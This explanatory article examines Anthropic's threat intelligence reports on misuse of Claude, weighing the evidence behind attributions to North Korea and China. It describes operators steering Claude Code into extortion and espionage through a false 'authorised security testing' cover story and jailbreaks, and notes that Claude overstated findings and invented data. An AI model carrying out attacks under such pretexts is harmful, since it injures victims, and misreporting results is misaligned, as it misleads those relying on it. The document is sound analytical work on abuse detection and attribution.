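# Anthropic's threat intelligence reports on North Korean and Chinese misuse of Claude

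## How Anthropic investigates misuse, and its March 2025 report

Anthropic is an American company that develops Claude, a family of AI models. People use Claude through a chat website, a programming interface (API) and Claude Code, a coding agent that can run commands and carry out multi-step tasks. Since April 2025, the company has published reports on people who used Claude for crime, espionage or propaganda. Security analysts call the person or group behind an operation like this a threat actor. The reports describe what the threat actor asked Claude to do, how far the operation got, how Anthropic responded and, in some cases, where the company thinks the threat actor comes from. Several name North Korea or China.

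Naming a country is the most disputed part of this work. A sentence such as "Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude" makes three claims: that people misused Claude, that they were in China, and that the Chinese government directed or paid them. Anthropic can often establish the misuse from its own records. Those records are weaker evidence of who the users were, and weaker still of who directed or paid them. Outsiders cannot inspect the records. Accusers are not neutral either. *Draw me like one of your French APTs* (2019), a conference paper on how security firms portray hacking groups, ties the differences between portrayals partly to each research team's "visibility, position and incentives". Once an accusation reaches a government, it is no longer a purely factual matter. Lin (2016), in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, observed that naming the ultimately responsible party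 raises legal, policy and political questions to a very large degree.

### What an AI company can and cannot see

Anthropic's best evidence is the conversation itself, which contains the user's prompts, the files they supplied and Claude's answers. The company can see more when someone uses Claude Code, because the results of the commands Claude runs pass back through the model. Like other paid online services, Anthropic also holds account details, payment records and the IP addresses from which people connect.

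Investigators can learn only a limited amount from connection addresses. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a cluster of ChatGPT accounts whose users wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese and connected through VPNs, which hide a user's real address, because OpenAI does not allow access from China. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China either, so anyone there who wants to use it has a reason to disguise their connection, whether or not they plan any other misuse.

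Anthropic can see little of what happens outside the conversation. It usually has no access to the victim's network, and it cannot follow malware or a phishing letter once the user has copied it elsewhere. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) says the company could see only the Claude side of the operation. A threat actor may also use several models at once. CNAS's *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They're Happening* (2026), an article from a Washington think tank that first ran in Lawfare, points out that Anthropic caught that campaign only because it took place on Anthropic's platform. Nobody monitors an open-weight model for misuse once a hacker has downloaded it and runs it on private machines.

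### From detection to publication

Anthropic's undated web page *Threat Intelligence* divides the company's work on misuse into six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. Anthropic takes the attribution step only "where the evidence allows".

Anthropic uses classifiers for much of its initial screening. These are Claude models prompted or fine-tuned to recognise particular kinds of violation during a conversation (Anthropic, *Building safeguards for Claude*, 2025). If a classifier detects what looks like a request for malware, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply altogether. Classifiers can both miss violations and flag harmless conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) found in *Clio* that Anthropic's classifiers had wrongly flagged several groups of programming questions that merely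 touched on security or networking. Such questions are hard to judge because a hacker and a professional security tester may ask for the same script.

Some abuse is visible only across many conversations, and Anthropic built its analysis tool Clio partly to detect it. A model first extracts attributes from each conversation, such as its topic. Software then converts the topic descriptions into lists of numbers and groups similar ones, and a model writes a title and summary for each group. In a test on 19,476 synthetic transcripts with known categories, Clio recovered the categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. In ordinary research, Clio discards small groups and removes private details. For safety work, Anthropic drops some of these protections, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. In one case, Clio found many accounts requesting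 search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were coordinated and removed them.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledged that Clio cannot determine what a user intends, and that it will miss a single extreme case because it looks for patterns across many conversations. It does not support analysis by geography either, so attributing activity to a country requires other evidence. Anthropic treated Clio's output as a lead and did not ban anyone automatically based on a cluster.

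A companion technique examines one user at a time. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes a system in which a model condenses each interaction to a few hundred tokens (short pieces of text), then reads hundreds of these summaries together and reports on the overall pattern. A request for Claude to click a button on a website could be software testing or part of a click farm that defrauds advertisers, and only the pattern across many interactions shows which. The model's report cites the interactions behind its conclusions so that a human reviewer can check them before the company acts. Reviewers judged 96% of the individual summaries accurate enough for deciding whether harm was involved.

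Anthropic says its investigators also look for misuse manually, by comparing unusual spikes in an account's activity with normal use, matching internal data against published security research, and watching social media, messaging platforms and hacker forums. The company also pays outside firms to monitor forums and black markets for leaked credentials and for jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards. Other leads come from public reporting and private exchanges with other organisations, which is how Anthropic found the North Korean accounts described in its *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025).

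When investigators identify one account, they look for related accounts and then ban them all. A ban cuts off the threat actor's access to Claude, but it also stops Anthropic from seeing what they do next. The company uses what it learned to adjust its classifiers and, when it thinks it is relevant, informs governments, industry partners and victims.

Publication is the last step and is highly selective. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. These were a subset of the bans, chosen because Anthropic had enough detail about them. The narrative reports cover far fewer cases. In its September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, Anthropic described the cases it selected as the most notable and novel activity it had found, not typical misuse.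 The number of cases that name China or North Korea therefore indicates little about those countries' share of all misuse.

### The ladder of attribution

Attribution is the judgement of who carried out an operation. It can stop at the level of an account, a group, a country or a government, and evidence that is good enough for one level may be useless for the next. *Conceptualizing a continuum of cyber threat attribution*, a paper from the security firm DomainTools, similarly argues that it makes sense to ask "how and to what degree" analysts have attributed something, rather than whether they have.

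Anthropic's logs link activity to an account, but they do not establish who was using it if somebody has stolen the account. Anthropic described a French-speaking hacktivist who worked for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let software use Claude at the key owner's expense. The hacktivist's traffic was mixed with that of the keys' legitimate owners, and the logs linked all of it to those owners.

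Analysts group accounts by looking for things that separate users would be unlikely to share, such as an identical, elaborate prompt, the same server, the same home-made tool or a reused nickname. *Six signals for threat attribution* sorts such evidence into the victim, the intent behind the targeting, tradecraft (the habits and methods of an operation), tooling, identity artifacts and infrastructure. Anthropic gives some of the groups it tracks a GTG number, short for Generative Threat Group, as in GTG-1002. The number is the company's own label for an actor it has seen abusing AI and does not by itself indicate nationality. Analysts used to take technical skill as a sign of a well-funded state service, but in September 2026 Anthropic wrote that sophistication was no longer a reliable signal of who is behind an operation, because AI now supplies so much of it.

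Evidence linking misuse to a country includes the language of the prompts, the users' working hours and public holidays, and servers or nicknames that investigators have seen before. All of this can mislead, because people work abroad, speak several languages and rent servers anywhere, and some plant false clues. The Cipher Brief, a publication on intelligence matters, has argued that such false flags can succeed without fooling intelligence services, since undermining public confidence in the attribution may be enough.

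"State-sponsored" means that a government directed or paid for the operation. This is a stronger claim than "based in" or "aligned with" a country. A Chinese-speaking hacker in a Chinese city may be a criminal, a student, a contractor or an officer. Direct proof would be an order, a contract, a payment or an intercepted message. Lin lists human and signals intelligence among the sources for attribution, but a private company will seldom have either. Instead, it tends to argue that the targets are ones the government would want, or that the methods and servers overlap with those of a group others have already tied to a state. Such arguments can be persuasive, but any mistake in the earlier attribution carries over into the new one. Anthropic wrote of a Russian case in September 2026 that its attribution was "consistent with" public reporting on a known group, which is a weaker claim than saying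 it had proved the link.

Analysts often rate their confidence in a judgement as low, medium or high to show how well the evidence supports it. OpenAI's reports express confidence through their wording. In February 2025, two months before Anthropic's first report, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* described threat actors who "appear to originate from China". OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* said that accounts promoting a body called the International Burke Institute "very likely originated in Russia". According to CFR's *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*, the institute disputed press coverage of that finding in a heated statement. *Official public political attribution of cyber operations*, a study by the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, found that only some government accusations mention evidence and few give a level of confidence.

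Outsiders can check part of the story using indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as internet addresses, domains or file signatures, that defenders can search for in their own logs. After the November 2025 campaign, Anthropic gave indicators only to organisations with which it had information-sharing agreements and was criticised for it, as CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reported. In September 2026 it published indicators for several cases. A match in a victim's logs would be good evidence of an intrusion, but it would not show which country the intruder worked from unless somebody had already linked the indicator to a known group.

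### The precedent of February 2024

Microsoft and OpenAI named states before Anthropic did. On 14 February 2024 they jointly announced that they had cut off five groups: Forest Blizzard from Russia, Emerald Sleet from North Korea, Crimson Sandstorm from Iran, and Charcoal Typhoon and Salmon Typhoon from China. The groups had used OpenAI's models for research, translation, debugging and drafting phishing messages. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) described the benefit to them as "limited, incremental" for malicious cyber tasks. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) explained that the company had observed activity from infrastructure it already associated with these groups and passed the leads to OpenAI. The attributions therefore rested on years of tracking outside the AI platform. Microsoft's claims also varied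 in strength. It linked Forest Blizzard to a numbered unit of Russian military intelligence, described the two Chinese groups as "state-affiliated", and introduced Emerald Sleet simply as a North Korean threat actor.

### The March 2025 report

Anthropic's first report in the series, *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude*, came out on 23 April 2025. It is called the March 2025 report because Anthropic detected the cases that month, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1054*. The report describes four cases, which Anthropic said it found and investigated with the help of Clio, hierarchical summarization and classifiers. Anthropic banned the accounts involved. It did not attribute any of the cases to a state or identify North Korea or China as the source of any of them.

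The most novel case was an "influence-as-a-service" business, which ran more than 100 fake accounts on Facebook and X for paying clients. Claude wrote posts in suitable languages and in the voice of each invented persona. It also decided whether each account should like, share, comment on or ignore real users' posts. The Hacker News (2025), drawing on Anthropic's longer paper, reported at least four campaigns. One promoted the United Arab Emirates as a business location and criticised European regulation. Others supported Albanian figures or political figures in Kenya, or dealt with cultural identity for Iranian audiences. The operators kept each persona's attributes and history in structured files to keep it consistent across platforms, and had the accounts answer accusations of being bots with humour and sarcasm. The operation reached tens of thousands of real accounts, though nothing went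 viral.

Here Anthropic came closest to naming a government. It wrote that the political narratives were "consistent with what we expect from state affiliated campaigns", but "we have not confirmed this attribution". The resemblance was in the messages, which is thin evidence, since a party, a company or a wealthy individual might pay for the same ones. In a hired operation, who ran the accounts is also a separate question from who commissioned the posts. Anthropic described the operator as a commercial service with clients in several countries and named neither the operator nor the clients.

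The other three cases were smaller, and Anthropic published no indicators of compromise for them. In one, a sophisticated actor used Claude to improve software that gathered leaked usernames and passwords for security cameras, and collected internet-facing targets to try them on. Some of the credentials came from Telegram channels that trade in data stolen by malware. Anthropic acknowledged that some of these techniques have legitimate uses and said it had judged the activity by its full context. It did not know whether the actor ever got into a camera.

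In the recruitment fraud, the operators posed as hiring managers from real companies and targeted job seekers mainly in Eastern Europe. They gave Claude text in clumsy English and asked it to rewrite the text as a native speaker would. Anthropic did not say where the operators were, and it had not confirmed any successful scams.

The last actor was a novice with limited coding skills. With Claude's help, this person progressed from a simple script generator to a graphical program for building malware that could evade security software and remain on an infected machine. The novice also used Claude to add facial recognition and dark-web scanning to a separate toolkit. Anthropic took the case as a sign that AI can help people build advanced tools they could not have written alone, though it had not confirmed any real-world use of the malware.

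## The August 2025 report on North Korean workers, data extortion and a Chinese intrusion

Anthropic published its second report on 27 August 2025. Unlike the first, it named both North Korea and China, attributing two cases to North Koreans and one to a "Chinese threat actor". The report most prominently featured an extortionist whom it did not tie to any country. Other cases involved a ransomware seller in Britain and several services for fraudsters.

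### North Korean IT workers

International sanctions make it hard for North Korea to earn money through trade. One way around them is to have programmers take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities and hand over their wages. Flare and IBM X-Force's *Inside the North Korean Infiltrator Threat* (2026), a study of the workers' browsing records and internal documents, describes this as a continuation of an older practice, in which North Korea sent restaurant and construction workers to China and Russia and took most of their pay. Programmers earn far more than those workers did. An employer who thinks the new hire lives in the United States sends a laptop to an American address, where an accomplice keeps it running so the worker can control it from abroad. Some accomplices host dozens of these laptops in what investigators call a laptop farm.

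Anthropic found such workers using Claude at every stage of the scheme. To build a persona, they asked for a professional background, a portfolio of past projects and cultural details to make it believable. In one example, the user asks whether a British university teaches computer science and then claims a master's degree from it. In another, the user asks what an Australian phone number looks like. Anthropic labels these examples "simulated", so they illustrate what its investigators saw but are not records that outsiders can examine.

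When applying for jobs, the workers had Claude tailor résumés to each advertisement, write cover letters, prepare interview answers and help during coding tests. Once hired, they used it to write code, answer colleagues and respond to feedback on their work. Anthropic estimated that about 80% of their use was consistent with holding a job. It also broke the activity down by subject:

| Subject | Share of activity | What it included |
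|---|---|---|
| Frontend development | 61% | Building the parts of websites and apps that users see |
| Programming and scripting | 26% | Python scripts and general coding tasks |
| Interview preparation | 10% | Mock interviews and practice answers |
| Backend development | 3% | Server software and interfaces between programs |

Anthropic did not explain what unit these percentages count, and it described the number of accounts only as "a large number". The table does not indicate the users' nationality, since an honest freelance web developer would ask Claude for much the same things. Anthropic linked the accounts to North Korea through the public reporting and private intelligence sharing that had led it to them, but it did not publish the underlying indicators.

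OpenAI saw very similar behaviour and made a weaker claim. In February, OpenAI's *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (2025) described users who invented job applicants and people to vouch for them, then wrote code and messages to colleagues after apparently being hired. They also asked for excuses to avoid video calls. OpenAI called this consistent with a scheme that others had linked to North Korea, but said it could not determine the users' locations or nationalities. It repeated that caution in June, when it distinguished core operators from contractors, some possibly in Africa, who filled in applications for them. A person doing the scheme's work may therefore not be North Korean. Anthropic may have had better leads than OpenAI, but readers can't judge that, and the behaviour alone supports only OpenAI's more cautious wording.

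The evidence for the scheme is much stronger, because American prosecutors have taken parts of it to court. In April 2026 the US Department of Justice, in *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, announced prison terms of 108 and 92 months for two men who ran laptop farms. Between about 2021 and October 2024, their group used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 companies and earned North Korea over $5 million. One overseas member also took export-controlled data from a Californian defence contractor. In October, the department's *Justice Department Announces Coordinated Actions to Combat North Korean Remote IT Worker* (2026) reported charges against 14 people, two arrests and the seizure of about 187 devices. Prosecutors said the two arrested Americans had helped North Koreans earn more than $3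 million from about 70 companies in 17 states (Greig, 2026, *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million*).

Other investigators have confirmed that the workers use AI. *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) recounts how the security company Nisos received an application in June 2025 from a supposed AI architect in Florida. The candidate's eyes moved across the screen as if reading, and the interviewers concluded that an AI tool was supplying the answers. When they asked how a hurricane they had made up had affected the candidate's home, the candidate reported minor wind and rain. Nisos then sent a rigged laptop to the delivery address, and its camera showed a closet full of machines. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) reports that a group the company calls Jasper Sleet used AI to put workers' faces into stolen identity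 documents and used voice-changing software to hide accents in interviews.

Anthropic's report credits "public reporting" for the claim that the North Korean workers held jobs at Fortune 500 companies. The accompanying announcement omitted that attribution and presented the jobs as part of what Anthropic had discovered. Semafor's *Hackers use Anthropic's AI in large-scale cybercrime attempt* (2025) then repeated the claim as Anthropic's discovery. The claim is plausible, since the Justice Department found many Fortune 500 companies among the victims in the April case. Axios' *How North Korea's IT army is hacking the global job market* (2025) also quoted nine security officials who said every Fortune 500 company they had encountered had hired such a worker. But none of this shows that the people behind the banned Claude accounts worked at those companies.

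The revenue figure of hundreds of millions of dollars a year comes from the FBI. The US Treasury later put the schemes' earnings at nearly $800 million for 2024, according to Baker McKenzie's *Multiple Governments Issue Joint Alert on North Korean IT Workers*. Anthropic could see people doing paid work, but it did not report tracing any wages to the North Korean government.

There is good evidence that the North Korean state directs the scheme as a whole, but it is harder to say which part of the state runs a given worker. Flare and IBM X-Force found an internal website where workers registered their machines and downloaded software, and linked it with moderate confidence to Ryonbong, a North Korean company under US sanctions. They also found evidence that many ministries, party bodies and front companies deploy their own workers, and concluded that analysts can seldom tie an individual to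 one of them. The AI Incident Database lists both "North Korean IT operatives" and "Government of North Korea" as alleged users of the AI in Anthropic's cases. Listing the government is a stronger claim about the Claude accounts than the published evidence supports.

### Whether the workers depend on AI

Anthropic called the North Korean workers' "complete dependency" on AI its most striking finding and wrote that they did not appear able to write code, fix errors or communicate professionally without Claude. North Korea used to train such workers for years at elite universities, and Anthropic thought this had probably limited how many it could deploy. Anthropic wrote in the report that AI had "effectively removed" this limit, and in the announcement that AI "has eliminated" it.

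Chat logs are poor evidence for this, because they record what people ask for and not what they can do unaided. A skilled programmer may ask Claude to build a settings page to save time. Some of the simulated prompts are stronger evidence, such as a question about how to check whether a common programming language is installed, but even an experienced developer can be new to a particular tool. The sample probably also overrepresents weaker workers, since those who need little help appear less in the logs.

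One account may also not correspond to one person. A researcher at the security firm SpyCloud Labs told Axios that people with very good English handle the interviews and then pass the job to a developer. Someone who writes clumsy English to Claude may therefore be a competent programmer whose colleague did the interview. Heavy use may also be due to workload. Tom's Hardware's *CrowdStrike report details scale of North Korea's use of AI* quotes the security company CrowdStrike as saying that the workers are not fluent in English and probably hold three or four jobs at once, so they need AI to keep up with the work and the messages.

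People who have dealt with the workers often describe them as capable. Axios called them "often exceptional at their jobs" eight days before Anthropic published its report. When Google warned one employer that a staff member was probably North Korean, the employer replied, "You guys better be right, because that is my best guy." Almost a year later, IC3's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), written by several governments, said that the workers "often possess high-level skills".

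The best evidence for Anthropic's view comes from Flare and IBM X-Force, who could see more of the working day than a single AI company can. For weeks or months, they watched workers paste a task into Google Translate, ask ChatGPT how to solve it, translate the answer, search for unfamiliar terms and then submit the code. Managers complained about the quality of the work, and one had to help a worker with routine version control. Some workers were eventually fired. But the same study describes people whom the state selected in childhood for mathematical ability and who generally had at least moderate English. Many wrote their messages in English first and translated them into Korean only to check the meaning, which suggests that they relied heavily on software but could communicate without it.

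The scheme was also lucrative before these tools existed. In May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the US government warned that a single worker could earn up to $300,000 a year and that together the workers brought in hundreds of millions. AI may still have helped the scheme grow. CrowdStrike (2025) counted more than 320 companies that the workers had infiltrated in 12 months, an increase of 220%, and credited generative AI for the rise. But the rise could also reflect more accomplices in the West, a shift from freelance work to full-time jobs, or investigators getting better at spotting the fraud. Anthropic did not show that North Korea now deploys people it would previously have turned down, which is the evidence needed to establish that AI had removed the training limit.

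Microsoft's more modest claim fits the evidence better. Microsoft described AI as helping the workers overcome language barriers, respond faster and meet expectations in areas they do not know well, while people still decide what to do. Anthropic's stronger claim was awkward for the company because it meant that Claude had helped fund a weapons programme, and heise online's *Threat report* remarked on how bluntly AI firms sometimes describe the impact of their own products. But Anthropic's claim was also about how much Claude can do, so the awkwardness is not a strong reason to believe it.

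### Contagious Interview

The second North Korean case concerns Contagious Interview, a hacking campaign in which people pose as recruiters and send software developers coding tests that contain malware. On 22 October 2024, a threat actor connected with the campaign created four Claude accounts but never used them. Anthropic's automated systems banned two immediately, and the actor abandoned the other two without sending a prompt.

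Anthropic presented this as a success for automated detection, although the system caught two of the four accounts and Anthropic inferred that the bans had led the actor to give up on the other two. Anthropic had to guess the accounts' purpose from the campaign's past methods, and suggested that the actor might have wanted help improving malware, writing messages to developers or running fake interviews.

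Anthropic had no conversations to study, so it based the attribution on the internet addresses and domains the actor used, which also appear in research by Google and Silent Push, a security company. This evidence is fairly specific, because few people have a reason to use a domain that serves a particular malware campaign. Other investigators can also compare the addresses with their own records. The evidence is not conclusive, since many VPN customers may share an address and the earlier research could be wrong.

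Anthropic listed Famous Chollima among the names for the group. CrowdStrike also uses that name for the IT workers, so two cases that Anthropic treated separately may be one group in CrowdStrike's records. This is one reason to be careful about combining statistics from different companies.

The bans did not stop the campaign. It had compromised more than 140 victims by August 2025, according to outside research that Anthropic cited. CrowdStrike (2026) reported that Famous Chollima's activity doubled in 2025. The hackers also used other AI models. In March 2026, Microsoft described signs of AI assistance in OtterCookie, one of the campaign's malware families, including emoji used as status markers and chatty comments in the code. Microsoft calls the group behind it Coral Sleet and says the group jailbroke AI models to get malicious code. Another North Korean group used Google's Gemini to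 research high-value targets, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*.

### GTG-2002 and data extortion

The extortion case involved much more serious misuse. Anthropic did not blame any state for it and described the person behind GTG-2002 as a cybercriminal who wanted money. The criminal stole victims' files and threatened to publish them, rather than encrypting them and selling back the key as attackers do with conventional ransomware.

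Anthropic wrote that the operation had potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including hospitals and other healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The stolen material included medical records, bank details and documents from a defence contractor. The ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin according to the report's detailed account, but occasionally exceeded $500,000 according to its summary. Anthropic did not say whether anyone paid.

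The case was unusual because the criminal had Claude Code run commands inside victims' networks, whereas many others had asked chatbots for advice or code and then carried out the attack themselves. Claude searched for vulnerable organisations, helped to break in, collected and sorted files, used the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. The criminal gave it standing instructions in a configuration file, along with a cover story about authorised security testing. Anthropic said that Claude made tactical and strategic decisions, but the criminal had set the goals and the preferred methods. In November, Anthropic described a more autonomous operation, GTG-1002.

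Anthropic published a simulated version of the configuration file, which includes a request for Claude to communicate in Russian, but it drew no conclusion about the criminal's nationality from this.

Outsiders have little to check because Anthropic did not name the victims and shared its technical indicators privately with partners and authorities. Press coverage such as Semafor's relied on the company's own account, so it does not independently confirm the attacks.

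### The intrusion in Vietnam

Anthropic gave the Chinese case a single page in the report. Over nine months, a threat actor used Claude in a campaign against Vietnamese critical infrastructure. Anthropic wrote that the actor "appears to have compromised" major telecommunications providers, government databases and agricultural management systems. In its announcement of the report, Anthropic more cautiously called the case an "attempt to compromise" telecommunications infrastructure. Anthropic's investigators found the actor by searching manually. They added monitoring and shared intelligence with the authorities, but the account of this case does not mention a ban.

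Anthropic reported that the actor used Claude in 12 of the 14 tactics in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacker behaviour maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. A tactic is a goal that an intruder pursues during an attack, such as getting into a network, avoiding detection or removing data. The actor therefore consulted Claude about nearly every part of the job, but the count does not measure how much Claude contributed, because a single question about a tactic could count as much as weeks of work on it. Anthropic described Claude as an assistant that gave advice, wrote code and analysed results, which is a smaller role than Claude Code had in the extortion case.

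Anthropic gave three reasons for calling the actor Chinese. The actor's techniques resembled those of Chinese APTs (advanced persistent threats, a term security companies mostly use for state-backed hacking groups). The actor wrote mainly in Chinese and asked Claude to reply in Chinese. The targets matched China's strategic interests in Southeast Asia.

These reasons are weaker evidence than the shared infrastructure in the Contagious Interview case. It would be quite surprising for an unconnected person to use the same servers as a North Korean malware campaign, but much less surprising for a Chinese-speaking criminal, or a hacker from Taiwan or Malaysia, to write to Claude in Chinese and break into a Vietnamese phone company. Outsiders also have to take Anthropic's word for the resemblance in tradecraft.

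Tradecraft is especially uncertain evidence of who is behind an attack when an AI model has done some of the work. In its account of the British ransomware seller, Anthropic wrote that attribution becomes harder because the style of the code reflects the AI. If Claude wrote the Vietnam actor's tools, their style is weaker evidence of where the actor learned to program.

The hacker's use of Chinese is better evidence here than Chinese text in a piece of malware would be, since few hackers would keep up a false language for nine months in conversations they thought were private. But it shows only that the hacker speaks Chinese, which people outside China also do. Anthropic was more careful elsewhere in the report, where it called a malware author who worked in Russian and English "Russian-speaking" rather than Russian.

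Only the choice of targets bears directly on whether a government was involved. Anthropic thought the campaign was probably meant to collect intelligence, which would fit a state agency or its contractor. But criminals and private data brokers also buy phone records and government databases. Anthropic said the actor's characteristics were "consistent with Chinese APT operations", but it did not call the actor state-sponsored, name a known group, give a confidence level or publish indicators that would let others test the link.

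## The November 2025 report on an espionage campaign attributed to China

On 13 November 2025, Anthropic published a report on a single espionage campaign, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. It had described the intruder in Vietnam only as Chinese, not as state-sponsored. Anthropic believed the campaign was the first documented large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention". Critics disputed both the attribution and this claim. Anthropic had better evidence for the claim than for the attribution, because it could see what Claude did but had to infer who was instructing it.

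### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. Logan Graham, who leads the company's Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, later told Congress that an automated system alerted human investigators within two weeks of the first attack that Anthropic could confirm (transcript in House Homeland Security Committee, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). Over the next ten days, the company traced the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and contacted the authorities.

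The hackers targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful of successful intrusions" but did not name the victims. It also saw signs that the hackers had passed their access to other teams to continue the spying.

The hackers had built a software framework that gave tasks to Claude Code, tracked its progress and connected it to ordinary open-source security tools. After an operator entered a target, Claude surveyed the target's systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. The operators misled Claude about the purpose of the work.

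People chose the targets, decided which data to take, and approved key steps such as moving from surveying a network to breaking into it and using stolen passwords to get further into the network. In one example Anthropic gave, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database and the person spent five to twenty minutes. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work and that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. In the earlier GTG-2002 extortion case, a person had directed the work much more closely.

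Anthropic based the 80–90% figure on the pace and volume of requests and other patterns of activity, but did not publish the calculation. It also described the figure inconsistently, as a share of "tactical work" in the full report, of the campaign in the blog post, and of the work that had previously required people in Graham's oral testimony. The first is the narrowest because it excludes building the framework. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that people had built the framework and that this was the hardest part. A share of tasks also does not measure their importance, since one decision to break into a ministry may matter more than hundreds of automated scans. Klein's other estimate, that the same work would have taken a team of about ten people, gives a clearer idea of what the hackers gained.

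Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data during the campaign. It reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Graham told Congress that most of the attempted intrusions failed and that the campaign used no fundamentally new techniques.

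### The grounds for naming China

The 13-page report contains no indicators of compromise and gives no grounds for attributing the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It describes the operation as "well-resourced" and "professionally coordinated", which is the closest it comes to a justification, but that description could also fit a criminal gang or a private contractor.

In the report, Anthropic stated without qualification that a Chinese state-sponsored group had conducted the operation. In its blog post and in a social media post of 13 November, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, it wrote that it had "high confidence" in the link. This wording is better because it makes clear that the link is a judgement by analysts and could be wrong.

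Anthropic explained its reasons for attributing the campaign to China only outside the report. Klein told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and that its targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security, an intelligence agency. The hackers mostly worked from 9 am to 6 pm, took weekends off and appeared to stop during a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was other evidence that he could not disclose. In December, Graham gave Congress similar reasons: technical evidence from the network the hackers used to disguise their connections, the overlap with known Chinese targets, and operators who kept to the Chinese working day, including lunch breaks, and observed national holidays.

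The network, which Graham described as a private one that the hackers controlled, could be the best of this evidence. If earlier investigators had tied the same machines to a Chinese state group, the link would be about as specific as the one in the Contagious Interview case. But Anthropic did not name the group or say who had made the earlier connection, so outsiders can't judge how strong the link is.

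The working hours are weaker evidence. Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia, the Philippines and Western Australia share China's time zone, and people there eat lunch at similar times. The holiday would narrow down the location, but neither Klein nor Graham named it. Less than four weeks passed between the first confirmed attack and the end of the ten-day investigation. China's official calendar for 2025 had no public holiday between early June and 1 October, so either the accounts were active outside that period or the holiday was not an official day off.

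None of this is direct evidence that the Chinese government ordered or paid for the campaign. The office hours suggest that the hackers had regular jobs, but those could have been at a private company. The targets are more informative, because a mixture of government agencies, chemical manufacturers and technology companies suits an intelligence service better than a gang seeking ransoms. Graham described the group variously as "sponsored" by, "backed" by and "affiliated with" the Chinese Communist Party, although affiliation is a much weaker claim than sponsorship. If Anthropic interpreted its records correctly, the reasons he and Klein gave make a Chinese operator likely and state direction plausible.

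### The missing evidence

Many security researchers complained that they could not check or use the report. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, wrote that "in terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report". The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quoted an offensive security specialist known as djnn, who listed what such reports usually contain, including domain names, file signatures and the names of the attackers' tools. Anthropic had published none of these. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees* reported that when a user asked Claude whether the paper contained any evidence for the Chinese attribution, Claude replied that it contained "no evidence whatsoever". This was a fair reading of the paper, but it does not show whether the attribution was correct.

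Toby Murray, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, explained in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (2025) that without indicators, other organisations could not tell whether the same hackers had attacked them too. He contrasted Anthropic's report with a recent advisory on Chinese state-sponsored espionage, in which the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its foreign partners had included detailed indicators. The Stack drew a similar contrast with Volexity, a security company that had published technical evidence in October about another suspected Chinese group using AI.

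Klein replied that Anthropic was sharing indicators privately but did not want to release them publicly. Graham later said that the recipients included other leading AI companies. According to a copy of a BleepingComputer article in the AI Incident Database, Anthropic did not answer the news site's requests for technical information.

A company may have good reasons to withhold details, such as protecting victims, hiding how it detects intruders, or leaving the authorities free to continue an investigation. These reasons justify leaving out the victims' names and perhaps the evidence that Klein would not discuss. They are less convincing for the addresses of the hackers' servers, since the hackers knew that Anthropic had caught them once it banned their accounts. Anthropic also published indicators for other cases in September 2026. The need for secrecy does not explain why the report gave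 no reasons for naming China, since Klein summarised some of them for a journalist within days.

### How autonomous the campaign was

Anthropic initially overstated the speed of the attack. In its 13 November blog post summarizing the report, it wrote that Claude had made "thousands of requests per second". The next day it corrected this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". The full report, which fewer people would read, already gave the lower rate.

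Even the lower rate is too fast for someone typing each request by hand. Anthropic wrote that the tempo "proves the use of an autonomous model", but a simple script can also send several requests a second. The speed is evidence of automation, not of how many decisions Claude made for itself. Anthropic's description of what Claude did between approvals, such as choosing which passwords to try on which systems, is better evidence of autonomy, though outsiders have not seen the underlying logs.

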